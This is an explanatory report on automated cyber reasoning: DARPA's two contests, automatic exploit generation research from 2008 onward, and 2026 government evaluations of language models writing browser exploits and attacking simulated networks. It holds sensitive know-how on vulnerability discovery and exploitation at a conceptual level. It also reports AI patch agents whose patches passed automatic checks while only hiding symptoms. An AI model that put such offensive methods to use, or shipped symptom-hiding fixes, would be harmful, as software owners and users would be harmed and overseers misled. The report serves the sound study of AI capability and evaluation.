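# What automated cyber reasoning competitions reveal about uneven AI capability growth

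## The two contests, the basic terms and the question

A cyber reasoning system is a program that finds, proves and repairs security flaws in other software without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, has held two public contests between such systems. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016, the systems attacked and defended programs written for the contest. In the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025, they used large language models and worked on real open-source code. Both contests left detailed public records of how machines took over different parts of a skilled job at different speeds.

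That record matters well beyond computer security because AI abilities have grown so unevenly. By 2026, AI models were finding serious flaws in some of the most heavily tested software in the world. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that the company's Mythos Preview model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reported that researchers, working partly with an OpenAI model, had found two critical, decades-old flaws in PHP, a programming language used by nearly 70% of websites. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single automated run that confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of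 the system on most of the world's servers, and generated patches for them. Each flaw would let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. The cost was roughly $1,280 per flaw, according to *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026).

Models have done much worse at judging research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices between pairs of AI safety research proposals with those of experienced researchers. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Almost all the models, including some at the top of general benchmarks, had scores that could not be distinguished from chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the order of the models means little, but the gap between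 models and people is too large to be explained by noise.

Agreement with experts is a weak standard because experts can be wrong together, so Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, ran the experiments. Six models read recent papers on language processing, proposed small follow-up experiments in sets of five, and ranked each set in advance. Separate AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI auditors judged the results. Of these, 194 passed the audit and a separate novelty check as sound, valuable and new. The models were weaker at choosing among their ideas than at producing good ones. Their first choices matched the auditors' favourite more often than random picks would, but Kanke found no evidence that they did better than simply taking the experiment the model had written down first.

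*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) shows why it is too coarse to say that models lack research judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn fixed the research problem in advance and scored the results automatically. The model under test designed a series of experiments, adjusting after each result, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn caution that this result may overstate progress, partly because they built their tasks to be easy to verify, with quick feedback. The models in *TASTE* made a single choice and got no feedback on it. The studies differ in other ways too, most obviously in that the models in *TasteVal* did not have to choose the problem. Still, the contrast suggests that how well AI performs may depend less on whether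 the work is coding or research than on whether it provides quick, reliable feedback.

### A ticket machine with a flaw

Suppose a customer types the number of tickets into a cinema's ticket machine, and the program works out the total, then divides it by that number to print a price per seat. The programmer forgot to make it check that the number is at least one. That omission is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that someone can use to make it do what its owner does not want. Nobody notices for years because customers always buy at least one ticket.

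When somebody types zero, the program tries to divide by zero and crashes. The zero is a proof of vulnerability, an input that triggers the flaw, usually causing a crash, so that a machine can confirm it. When somebody types minus three, the program calculates a negative price and pays out coins. The minus three is an exploit, an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain some control over the software. A patch is a change to the software meant to remove a vulnerability while keeping everything else working, in this case a line that rejects any number below one.

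In real software, getting from a proof to an exploit is seldom as easy as going from zero to minus three. Sabin quotes researchers at the security firm Wiz, who said of the PHP flaws that demonstrating an attack took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". Defenders have long relied on that difficulty to give them time to fix flaws.

Two older techniques for finding vulnerabilities recur throughout the history of the subject. The first, fuzzing, means running a program on many varied inputs and watching for crashes. Most modern fuzzers also keep any input that reaches a new part of the program and vary it further. A fuzzer at the ticket machine would type thousands of numbers a second and would try zero almost at once. But a fuzzer that happened to type only positive numbers could run the division a million times without finding the flaw, because the line fails only when it runs with a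 value that breaks it. Something similar presumably explains why the FFmpeg flaw went undetected even though tests had reached that code five million times.

Fuzzing also does badly when very few inputs can pass a check. Suppose the faulty calculation runs only after the customer enters a seven-digit voucher code, and the program accepts a code only if three times the code, plus seven, equals 6,172,846. A random guess has one chance in ten million. Symbolic execution, which means working out by logic which inputs would lead a program down a given path, treats the code as an unknown *x* and solves 3*x* + 7 = 6,172,846 to get *x* = 2,057,613. Symbolic execution has difficulty when there are too many paths to work through. A program that makes thirty yes-or-no decisions in a row can have more than a billion paths, and real programs make far more decisions than that.

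Large language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text and code, brought a different approach. Such a model can read the ticket program much as a programmer would and identify the missing check. A language-model agent is a large language model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. It opens files, runs the program, reads the error message and tries something else. Developers improve agents partly through reinforcement learning, training in which a model makes attempts and is adjusted to favor those that earn reward. For the ticket machine, developers could reward any attempt that crashes the program, so no person would have to mark the attempts.

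### From capture the flag to real code

Human experts had their own security contests long before machines did. In capture the flag, as Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* describes it, they take software apart, hunt for deeply hidden flaws and write secure replacements. In the attack-and-defence version, every team runs a copy of the same software, and the flag is a piece of secret data inside an opponent's copy. A team proves its attack worked by producing the flag, so referees don't have to judge how clever the attack was. Each team must also keep its own copy working while protecting it, because otherwise it could secure the software simply by switching it off.

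DARPA modelled the Cyber Grand Challenge on these tournaments, but without human players. DARPA's *CGC* described finding and countering software flaws as still "effectively artisanal" while attackers held the advantage, and the agency wanted defences that worked at machine speed. More than 100 teams entered. Seven systems reached the final, held alongside the hacker convention DEF CON in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, and played 96 rounds on an isolated network. They received custom programs that nobody had analysed before. They had to find the vulnerabilities, patch their own copies and probe their opponents' copies, and the scoring also took account of whether the software still worked. The programs ran on an operating system built for the contest, so the systems did not have to deal with much of the complexity of ordinary computing.

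The AI Cyber Challenge did not use purpose-built programs. DARPA ran it with ARPA-H, the US government's agency for advanced health research, to secure the open-source software beneath critical infrastructure, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied models, computing or advice. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK*, drawing on the organisers' database and the finalists' code. Several of them work at Georgia Tech, which also supplied part of one finalist team. Forty-two teams competed in the 2024 semifinal. In the 2025 final, seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. They worked through 53 challenges in the programming languages C and Java. Some challenges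 required searching a whole codebase, and others required checking one recent change. The organisers wrote and planted most of the vulnerabilities by hand, taking inspiration from old real ones, so that models could not reproduce the answers from their training data.

The second contest used real projects with codebases of 16,000 to 4.9 million lines, which made the work messier. Systems in the first contest had to craft exploits against rivals who were patching at the same time. In the second, they had no opponents to exploit, a crash was enough to prove a vulnerability, and most of the points were for repair. Scores from 2016 and 2025 therefore measure different tasks, and comparing them does not show how much progress was made in between.

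### From crash to patch to report

A checker is any automatic procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. A checkable success signal is a verdict on an attempt that a checker can give quickly, with few resources and few errors. The second contest is also useful because its three main kinds of submission (proofs of vulnerability, patches and verdicts on reports) differ considerably in how fully they meet these conditions.

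When an input crashes a program, that is close to decisive evidence of a flaw. Most of the remaining errors are real flaws that testing misses. Zhang and colleagues describe one vulnerability in the final that crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but systems that ran it only once discarded valid proofs. Another flaw, an arithmetic error, showed up only when the right detection tool was switched on. A crash also doesn't show whether another crash comes from the same flaw, or whether anyone could exploit it.

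A patch is harder to check because it has to remove the flaw without changing anything else. In the cinema example, one programmer makes the machine reject zero but forgets about minus three. Another makes it reject every order except a single ticket. Both changes stop the crash and pass a test that buys one ticket and checks the printout. A passed test suite is evidence about the cases someone thought to include in it.

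Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters in an experiment after the contest. They gave the contest's 63 planted vulnerabilities, with working proofs of each, to two patch-writing agents: Claude Code, a general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a simple agent specialised in security patches. Both ran on an early-2025 model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An automatic checker confirmed that the patched software compiled, that the proof no longer crashed it and that the project's own tests passed. Two people then independently reviewed the patches that passed every check, and rejected 20 of the 53 from Claude Code and 26 of the 57 from MultiRetrieval. Some patches hid the symptom, for example by capping how many times a loop could run when the real fault was that the loop never ended. One stopped a crash in an image library but left the colours wrong at the edges of pictures. Newer models may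 well write better patches, but the checker's weakness does not depend on where a patch came from. Model usage for both agents cost about $340, and the human review took two person-weeks.

To address this weakness, the organisers ran each patch against every team's proofs, which catches some patches that block only the one known input. So a task's place on the scale depends partly on how much effort people put into building better checkers.

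Judging reports is harder still. During the final the organisers sent out 13 alerts of the kind that code-scanning tools produce, eight valid and five false, and the systems had to say which were which. A matching crash can confirm such an alert, but no number of runs without a crash can prove it false. A correct verdict earned at most one point, compared with two for a proof and six for a patch, and Zhang and colleagues explain the low figure partly by calling the validation of reports "semi-subjective". The task is harder for the people who maintain real software, because they have no answer key, as the organisers did, and must also do triage, which means deciding which reported vulnerabilities are real, new and important enough to act on. A negative price may lose the cinema no money if its machines take only cards, but it is an emergency if the same program runs in 400 cinemas. Running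 the program can't distinguish these situations. Triage is therefore a judgment-heavy task, meaning that only informed people, or slow events in the world, can settle whether it was done well. Choosing between research proposals is another such task.

Crash, patch and report thus form a gradient within a single field, with the same code, machines and contest rules. This makes the contests useful for testing whether the gradient predicts where AI advances first. If it does, automated discovery should be ahead of automated repair, and repair ahead of triage, both in the contests and in the years since. Finding that order would not establish the cause. Discovery could be ahead because it is easier, or because it received more money and better data, and ruling out these explanations would require comparisons with other fields.

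The other question is whether forecasters can use the gradient. Forecasters of dangerous AI capabilities mostly extend the trend of past test scores, which are easiest to collect where answers are easy to check. Serious cyberattacks and autonomous AI research both combine steps whose success is clear quickly with steps whose success stays unclear for months. A forecaster who knew which steps AI would master first, and how much longer the rest would take, would have information about progress on the whole task that no single benchmark trend provides.

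## Programs that write exploits: research from 2008 to 2026

In the AI Cyber Challenge, a crash was enough to prove a vulnerability. An exploit must also give somebody control of the software, and writing one has long been among the rarer skills in computer security. Checking one is much easier, since a machine can run it to test whether it works. Researchers began trying to automate exploit writing years before DARPA's first contest, and by 2012 their programs could write exploits for some real software. Progress then slowed until researchers began using language models for the task.

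### Three early systems

A company that publishes a patch also gives away a clue, because anyone can compare the old version with the new one and see roughly where the flaw was. Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), built a system to turn that clue into an attack. Let P be the old program, P′ the patched one and φ a safety policy, meaning a rule that labels any run of a program safe or unsafe. The system had to find an input x for which

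φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe.

The system generated an exploit for each of the five Microsoft programs in the experiment, usually within a few minutes. For three of the five, the researchers knew of no public exploit. They were worried because computers don't all fetch an update at once. Another team had found that it took about 24 hours for 80% of machines to check Windows Update for a new patch. An attacker who received the patch early could use it to generate an exploit and attack machines that didn't have the patch yet.

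The definition of success was generous, however. Typing zero into the cinema's ticket machine counts as a success because the old program crashes and the patched one refuses the order, but nobody gains any coins. *Automatic patch-based exploit generation*, an April 2008 blog post from Errata Security, objected that the researchers did not use "exploit" to mean a working exploit and had automated only one of many steps. The results support much of this objection. For three of the programs, the input at first caused only a crash, and the researchers had to launch the attack repeatedly before an attempt gained control. A fourth input exposed protected files, and the fifth froze the machine.

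Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, set a stricter standard. Brumley was one of them, and they acknowledged that the 2008 work had not demonstrated an exploit that opens a shell, a prompt at which an attacker can run commands. In the new system an input x counted as an exploit only if two conditions held together:

bug(x) ∧ exploit(x) = true.

To count as an exploit, an input must break the program's safety rules and achieve the attacker's goal, which here is to open a shell. The system read a program's source code, searched for a flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it to see whether a shell opened. The researchers described it as the first system to do all of this automatically.

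AEG, an automatic exploit generation system published in 2011, produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, taking just under two minutes each on average. Two of the exploits used flaws that nobody had reported before. Ten needed no hints, five needed the user to supply part of the input, and one needed a complete sample request. The programs came from public lists of known vulnerabilities, so the results don't show how often AEG would succeed on software in general.

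Most commercial software comes without its source code. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) described Mayhem, which writes exploits without needing that code. It was an early version of the system that later won the Cyber Grand Challenge. Mayhem produced a working exploit for each of the 29 vulnerable programs the researchers downloaded, 22 for Linux and seven for Windows. Two of the flaws were previously undocumented. Each exploit took between two seconds and nearly four hours to produce.

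In ten of the 29 cases, though, the researchers started Mayhem from an input that already crashed the program, so much of the search for the flaw was already done. Mayhem could depend heavily on that help. In a further test on six programs, they gradually shortened the crashing input, and for most of the programs, removing a single character at some point could make Mayhem fail to find the flaw within the time limit.

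### What happened on software nobody had picked

*The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes running Mayhem on all 37,391 programs then available for Debian, a free operating system. The run produced 2.6 million crashes, which the team traced to 13,875 new bugs. Mayhem produced exploits that opened a shell for 250 of them. Brumley put the cost at 28 cents per bug and $21 per exploit.

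Of the 13,875 bugs, 250 (1.8%) became exploits. An earlier paper on the project helps to explain why the share was so low. *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues, 2014) reported 11,687 bugs across 33,248 Debian programs, with 152 of the bugs (1.3%) confirmed as exploitable. Only 224 of the crashes showed the kind of damage that the system knew how to turn into control, and it produced exploits for about two thirds of them. The system therefore did fairly well on the kind of flaw it was built for, and the overall share was low almost entirely because 98% of the bugs did not show that kind of damage.

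Some of the other 98% were surely ordinary crashes with no security value, but others may have been exploitable in ways the system could not recognise. The study's results cannot separate the two groups. They also cannot show how dangerous the successful exploits were. A shell has only the permissions of the program it came from, so an attacker who could already run that program with the same permissions gains little.

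The number of bugs is an estimate because the 2014 team grouped crashes automatically, by the chain of function calls that led to each one. This method can count one flaw as several or several as one. In *Enhancing symbolic execution with veritesting*, a set of notes on the paper, the researcher Reid called the cost per bug an imperfect measure for this reason and because computing prices change.

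ForAllSecure, the company Brumley co-founded to develop Mayhem, also dates the larger run to 2014. The $21 price per exploit seems to mix the two sets of results. At 28 cents each, 11,687 bugs cost about $3,270, or $21.50 for each of 152 exploits. The same calculation with 13,875 bugs and 250 exploits gives $15.50. Both figures cover only computing time, not the years of research behind the system.

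Brumley compared the $21 with the $145,000 that one expert earned for three working exploits at a 2016 hacking contest. But the expert had broken into fully updated web browsers, whose makers spend heavily on security, and the prize did not measure what the work cost. Mayhem's successes were the easiest ones among tens of thousands of programs, many of which had probably never had a serious security test. The comparison shows how cheaply a machine could search large numbers of programs for the kinds of flaws it could exploit. It doesn't show what a machine-made browser exploit would cost, because Mayhem had not produced one.

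Reporting the Debian crashes also took human work. By the time of their paper, the 2014 team had reported only 1,043 crashes to Debian, and the maintainers had fixed 162 bugs. Each crash came with a test case that a machine could rerun, and none of the reports was marked as impossible to reproduce. But the researchers wrote that they spent most of their time on practical problems such as finding the right developer and disclosing possible vulnerabilities responsibly.

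### Why a task that proves itself still stalled

Few tasks can be checked as reliably as exploit writing. The 2011 system ran each exploit against the real program and checked whether it opened a shell. Mayhem also reported a flaw only when it had a working exploit. An exploit that gained control proved the flaw was real, so nobody had to argue about whether the report was a false alarm.

Even so, the checker worked only if someone had specified the goal in a form a machine could recognise. In the 2008 experiment, the researchers had to confirm two of the five results by hand because they had built no automatic test for leaked files or a frozen machine. Similarly, if a monitor on the cinema's machine detected only crashes, it would miss a customer who ordered minus three tickets and took the coins.

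A failed search for an exploit did not prove that a bug could not be exploited, just as a run without a crash does not prove that a program has no bugs. Defenders deciding which of their thousands of known bugs to fix first could therefore trust the system when it found an exploit, but they learned little when it didn't.

The first major obstacle was the number of paths through a program, which had long limited symbolic execution. Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues gave the example of a seven-line program that reads 100 characters and counts how often the letter B occurs. Each character either is or isn't a B, so there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible paths, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. The program has a bug that appears only when the count is exactly 75. Four leading tools, including Mayhem, failed to find the bug within an hour. The team's new method, which analyses many paths together where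 possible, found it in 47 seconds. Clever engineering could therefore let tools handle far more paths in suitable code, but larger programs had more complicated branches, and some of the formulas that combined several paths became too hard to solve.

The systems were also limited to the types of flaw their designers had programmed them to handle. The 2011 system and Mayhem each handled two types that were already well known. Brumley wrote in 2018 that a machine would look only for the vulnerabilities it had been programmed to find, while people could invent new classes of attack. A person had to understand each new type of flaw and define success before the machine could apply that knowledge at scale.

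Operating systems had adopted general defences that make it harder to take control of a program through a flaw, even when the flaw remains. The 2011 system did not address these defences. Cha and colleagues did not try to bypass them either, and said the defences would probably stop the exploits that Mayhem generated. They pointed to separate work by their group on adapting exploits to two such defences, but did not combine it with Mayhem. The published success rates therefore describe easier conditions than those on a well-protected machine.

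In a set of posts titled *PhD Thesis*, Heelan, who worked on the problem from 2009, saw a deeper fault in the design. Systems up to and including those in the Cyber Grand Challenge were built on the assumption that a crashing input could be turned into a finished exploit in one step. But real exploits are often multi-stage programs, and the original crash may be only a starting point that the expert later discards. In a 2016 review of the field, Heelan found almost all the systems still concentrating on one type of flaw and nobody working on browsers or operating system kernels.

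On this account, knowing for certain whether a finished exploit worked was not enough to guide the search for one. A method that improves by trial and error needs a way to tell which failed attempts came closer, and nearly every attempt gives the same result, "no shell". Heelan divided exploit writing into stages, gave each stage its own measure of progress, and let a person fill in any stage the machine could not manage. Heelan tested this approach on ten known flaws in two language interpreters, and expected the future to look more like this cooperation between people and tools than like fully automated systems.

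### Language models and the most severe exploits

By 2026, language-model agents were writing exploits for one of the targets missing from Heelan's list. The clearest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test advanced models. In July 2026 they assessed Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights, meaning anyone could download and run it. CAISI (2026) published the joint results, which both institutes described as preliminary.

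One part of the assessment used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, where Mayhem also began. It has 41 tasks, each based on a real vulnerability from after 2023 in the same component of a widely used web browser. The model is given a known vulnerability and must develop an exploit for it. The benchmark records how far the model gets, from reaching the faulty code and reproducing the crash up to arbitrary code execution, or making the software run whatever instructions the attacker chooses.

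The most capable closed models reached that most severe level, a full exploit, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 never reached it, and neither did GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model of the previous month, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* noted. Both made progress on the lower steps, and Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The newer model's higher overall score doesn't reveal that neither model produced a full exploit.

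Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks, but it might still succeed occasionally. If the tasks were independent, a model with a true success rate of 7% would fail all of them about one time in twenty. This uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between Kimi K3 and models that succeeded about half the time.

The institutes tested the US closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do. The public versions have those safeguards on, so an ordinary customer would not get 20 out of 41. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks, so refusals don't explain its score of zero. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can find the vulnerability. Every task also concerns the same component, so success may not carry over to other software.

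These conditions are still a much harder test than Mayhem faced in 2012. Heelan found that nobody was attempting targets such as browsers in 2016. One plausible explanation for the advance is that a language model does not need a separate module for each type of flaw. It can read the code, write a program with several stages, run it and change the plan when a stage fails. This is close to how Heelan described experts working, and milestones like those in ExploitBench supply the intermediate feedback that earlier systems lacked. The joint assessment did not test this explanation.

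It does show that a good checker is not enough. All the models were scored on the same tasks by the same standard, yet their results at the top level ranged from none to about half. Exploits could be checked just as well in 2012, but the systems trying to write them were less capable then. By July 2026, only some models were capable enough.

Broader tests showed a smaller gap between open and closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published before the institute had tested Kimi K3, compared models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, but trailed by nearly seven months on longer simulated attacks. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so open models seemed to be catching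 up. However, the short tasks mixed exploitation with other skills such as cryptography, and the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched were older than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. The zeros on ExploitBench are a reason to take the warning seriously, since a model can be only a few months behind on a broad set of tasks and still completely lack the most dangerous skill.

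Kimi K3 could still do harm despite that absence. In the other part of the joint assessment, models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models, and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The strongest closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route to the end, so it was easier to attack than a well-run company's, but many real intrusions don't require much more. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, observed that the AI-run campaigns known so far had relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A forecaster who assumed that open-weight models must be able to write full browser exploits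 before they can break into poorly protected networks would therefore expect such break-ins too late.

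## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge: results and scoring

In the research at Carnegie Mellon, Mayhem only had to find flaws and write exploits. In the Cyber Grand Challenge final, it also had to protect its own programs, choose when to install each patch and keep running without human help. The 96 rounds took just over nine hours, according to Lunge Technology. Mayhem beat six other systems to win the $2 million first prize, and DARPA (2016) announced that the contest had given "clear proof of principle" for automated work at machine speed. But judging by the detailed scores, a system that did nothing would probably have come third.

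### The score rule

DARPA put 82 programs into the game, usually about 15 at a time, and each contained at least one vulnerability that its author had planted. In every round a system could submit patches for its own copies of the programs and exploits for the referees' computers to run against rivals' copies. In the qualifying round an exploit only had to cause a crash, but in the final it had to show control over the crash or extract four bytes of secret data. The contest's operating system offered programs only seven basic functions, compared with more than 300 in Linux. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), written by the team that built the third-placed system, Mechanical Phish, suggests that this simplicity did more than anything else to make the contest possible.

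The organisers ruled out expert judgement in the scoring because the machines would submit far too much for people to mark. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explained how they designed the automatic alternative. For each program in each round, a team's score was

score = availability × security × evaluation × 100.

Availability, from 0 to 1, measured how well the team's copy of a program still worked. Each program's author supplied a generator that could produce thousands of tests with known correct answers. The referees' computers ran the tests and measured speed, memory use and file size. The availability score was the lower of the function and performance results. A patch could add up to 5% to running time or memory use without penalty. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the copy in that round and 1 otherwise. Evaluation started at 1 and rose by a sixth for each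 rival the team exploited, reaching 2 if it exploited all six.

Suppose the cinema's ticket program had been one of the 82. A system that exploits all six rivals, while its own copy works perfectly and resists attack, earns 1 × 2 × 2 × 100 = 400 points. If it exploits only two rivals, it earns 267. A system that does nothing keeps the original program, which works perfectly for ordinary customers. It earns 1 × 2 × 1 × 100 = 200 points if no rival has an exploit and 100 if one does, so a flaw that nobody attacks doesn't lower its owner's score.

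### An idle system in third place

The blogger fuzyll (2016) applied this rule to the raw data that DARPA released, assuming that an exploit that worked on any rival in a given round would also have worked on an idle system. The idle system would have finished with 258,500 points, enough for the $750,000 third prize. Mayhem beat that score by about 4.5%, and five of the seven real systems finished below it.

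*A League of Extraordinary Machines* (Davidson, 2017), a talk by a member of the second-placed team, ranked the systems on each part of the score. The table combines those rankings with each system's total score and Team Shellphish's count of the programs it exploited.

| System | Points | Programs exploited | Defence rank | Offence rank | Availability rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
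| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| *Idle system (calculated)* | 258,500 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The theoretical maximum was 568,800 points, or 400 for every program in every round. No system could have reached it, because an exploit took effect only in the round after a team submitted it. The idle score is a more useful comparison, though fuzyll gave two caveats. The calculation assumed that DARPA's recorded scores were correct, and it missed any exploit that would have worked on the original program but failed in the game because every rival had already patched it.

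Team Shellphish thought there were probably few such exploits, since Mayhem patched only ten programs and so left most of its copies open to attack. The team's calculation also put an idle system third, with 255,678 points. That total is lower because the team assumed that once an exploit had worked on any rival, it would keep working on the idle copy for as long as the program remained in play. Neither calculation gave the real systems extra points for attacking the idle one, so the exact ranking is less certain than the general result.

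Mayhem's narrow margin also understates how well it performed while it was working properly. In its best stretch, rounds 7 to 25, it scored about 24% more than the idle system would have, according to fuzyll's round-by-round figures. Its lead stopped growing after round 37, and over the remaining 58 rounds it scored 385 points fewer than the idle system would have.

Part of the reason was that Mayhem broke down. Its attacks rarely succeeded after round 49, by which point it had made 185 of the 187 successful captures of secret data that Team Shellphish counted. In round 68, the referees recorded in DARPA's *CFE Event Log* (2016) that Mayhem was still uploading exploits for a program they had withdrawn in round 51. Its builders asked for a restart. The referees paused the game, found no evidence of a fault in their own equipment and put the request to the other teams, who refused it. Mayhem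 never stopped completely, although Fuzyll wrote that it did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds. It was still uploading valid replacement programs in round 86.

Mayhem's builders never established the cause of the fault. They told Vamosi in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, their company's podcast, that one theory was that Mayhem received data faster than it could process it and fell further behind. DARPA's practice sessions had usually lasted about half an hour, too short to expose a fault that took hours to develop. Keeping a system running unattended was again a problem in the AI Cyber Challenge.

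### Hard problem or badly designed game?

In the qualifying round, the organisers ran their own exploits against every team's programs, so an idle system would have scored zero. They dropped those exploits for the final because they expected them to rarely work once teams started replacing the programs. Only a rival's successful attack could then lower a team's security score, and rivals exploited just 20 of the 82 programs.

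Fuzyll defended the design and took the idle system's score as a sign that the problem was difficult and the systems incomplete. The numbers support much of this defence, since the idle system would have earned only 142,200 points if rivals had exploited every program in every round. But the scoring rule itself gave full marks for security to a program with an undiscovered flaw. Price and colleagues acknowledged that using their own exploits in the final might have encouraged more defence and shown the systems' patching ability better. The idle system's high score is therefore good evidence that the attacks were weak, but it shows little about how well the systems could repair software.

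Much of the weakness in attack came after a system had found a flaw. Mechanical Phish found crashes it judged exploitable in more than 40 programs but produced exploits for only 15. Team Shellphish blamed some of the shortfall on programming and scheduling errors. In *Mechanical Phish*, the team's later account, Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) described a more basic limit. Human experts often prepare a program carefully before triggering its flaw, but the system could not go back and do this. It depended on the crashing input having already left the program in a suitable state.

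The contest-wide figures show the same pattern. In the qualifying round, where a crash was enough, the teams together found flaws in at least 99 of 131 programs, or about three quarters, according to LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016). In the final, where they needed exploits, the share was one quarter. The comparison is rough because the programs differed and the systems had less time for each one in the final. Not all of the successes were on the intended flaws. Chris Eagle, one of the organisers, wrote in a message quoted in Auto's *DARPA CGC Recap* (2017) that the systems had found unintended vulnerabilities in at least five of the 20 programs.

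Successful defences often did not fix the underlying flaw. The organisers wanted patches that did, and they hoped the penalties for extra time and memory would discourage generic protections, which, like those in operating systems, leave the flaw in place. But the contest programs were so small that almost any change could appear to add a lot of overhead, so the organisers padded each one with an unneeded document and a calculation that read through it. Teams learned that they could remove the padding and use the time and memory saved for generic protections. All of Mechanical Phish's patches were generic. The checker could measure whether a program worked and whether anyone had exploited it, but not whether a patch had removed the flaw.

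### Why a correct patch could lose points

Installing a patch also reduced the program's score to zero for one round, to imitate the harm of taking a real service offline, and let rivals download and study the patched version.

Suppose a program has *r* rounds left, including the one lost to patching, and the chance that a rival can exploit it in all of them is *p*. Ignoring points for attacks, a team that leaves the program alone can expect 200*r* − 100*pr* points, while a team that installs a perfect patch gets 200(*r* − 1). The patch is therefore worth installing only if *pr* is greater than 2. With ten rounds left, *p* must be above 20%. If the patch slows the program enough to cut its availability to 0.95, the threshold rises to 29%.

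Team Shellphish expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the programs, so it had Mechanical Phish patch everything it could, but rivals exploited only 24%. The patches also did worse than the team expected. In earlier tests, fewer than 2% had broken a program or slowed it too much, but in the final the system had to withdraw 17 of its 78 patches. Some of the trouble may have come from how performance was measured. After Mechanical Phish patched one program in round 39, the recorded performance of all its other patched programs dropped sharply for two rounds, and it withdrew those patches as well.

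The team estimated that it lost about 17,000 points while programs were offline for patching. It also calculated that its system would have finished second with 267,065 points if it had never patched, and first with 271,506 if it had patched each program only after launching its own exploit. The team called these recalculations fantasy because every team could find decisions to regret and because they assumed that rivals would still have played as they did.

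Patching everything was a poor strategy because each patch could gain so little. Fuzyll's totals imply that the average program was open to a working exploit for just over three rounds. An unpatched copy lost 100 points in each of those rounds, so a perfect defence could save about 316 points per program, but a system lost 200 points by installing it. Patching everything could gain points overall only if nearly every patch worked the first time and was in place before the attacks began. Davidson calculated that only two of the seven systems, Mayhem and Xandra, saved more points on programs that rivals attacked than they lost by changing programs nobody attacked.

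The contest had a fast, automatic checker for exploits and patches, but the systems had no such feedback on whether to deploy a patch. A system could test an exploit on its own copy of the software, but it could not reliably find out whether a rival had one. The game reported crashes, but a crash did not mean that an attacker had gained control. As a rule of thumb, Mayhem's builders therefore assumed that if Mayhem found a bug within seconds, rivals would probably find it too, so it was worth patching. They also had Mayhem send attacks that did not work, hoping that rivals would waste a round patching.

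In *How Shall We Play a Game?* (2017), Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues later showed how a computer could work out such decisions. In their model, no player knows who else has found a flaw, an opponent can copy an attack after seeing it, and a patch reveals where the flaw was. The best plan can then be a sequence, such as patching first and attacking two rounds later. They calculated that their method would have greatly improved Mechanical Phish's result. In the final, though, people had chosen the patching policies in advance. The mistake that hurt Mechanical Phish's score most was a wrong guess by its designers, so it is weak evidence about whether machines can make this kind of decision well.

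### Mayhem against human teams

The next day Mayhem entered DEF CON's human capture-the-flag contest. The organisers, LegitBS, had rebuilt that year's event around the Cyber Grand Challenge format so that the winning machine could take part. Human teams had to use the same stripped-down operating system, submit their exploits to a referee and lose a round whenever they patched. DARPA (2016) quoted its programme manager, Mike Walker, as saying that any result other than last place would be shocking.

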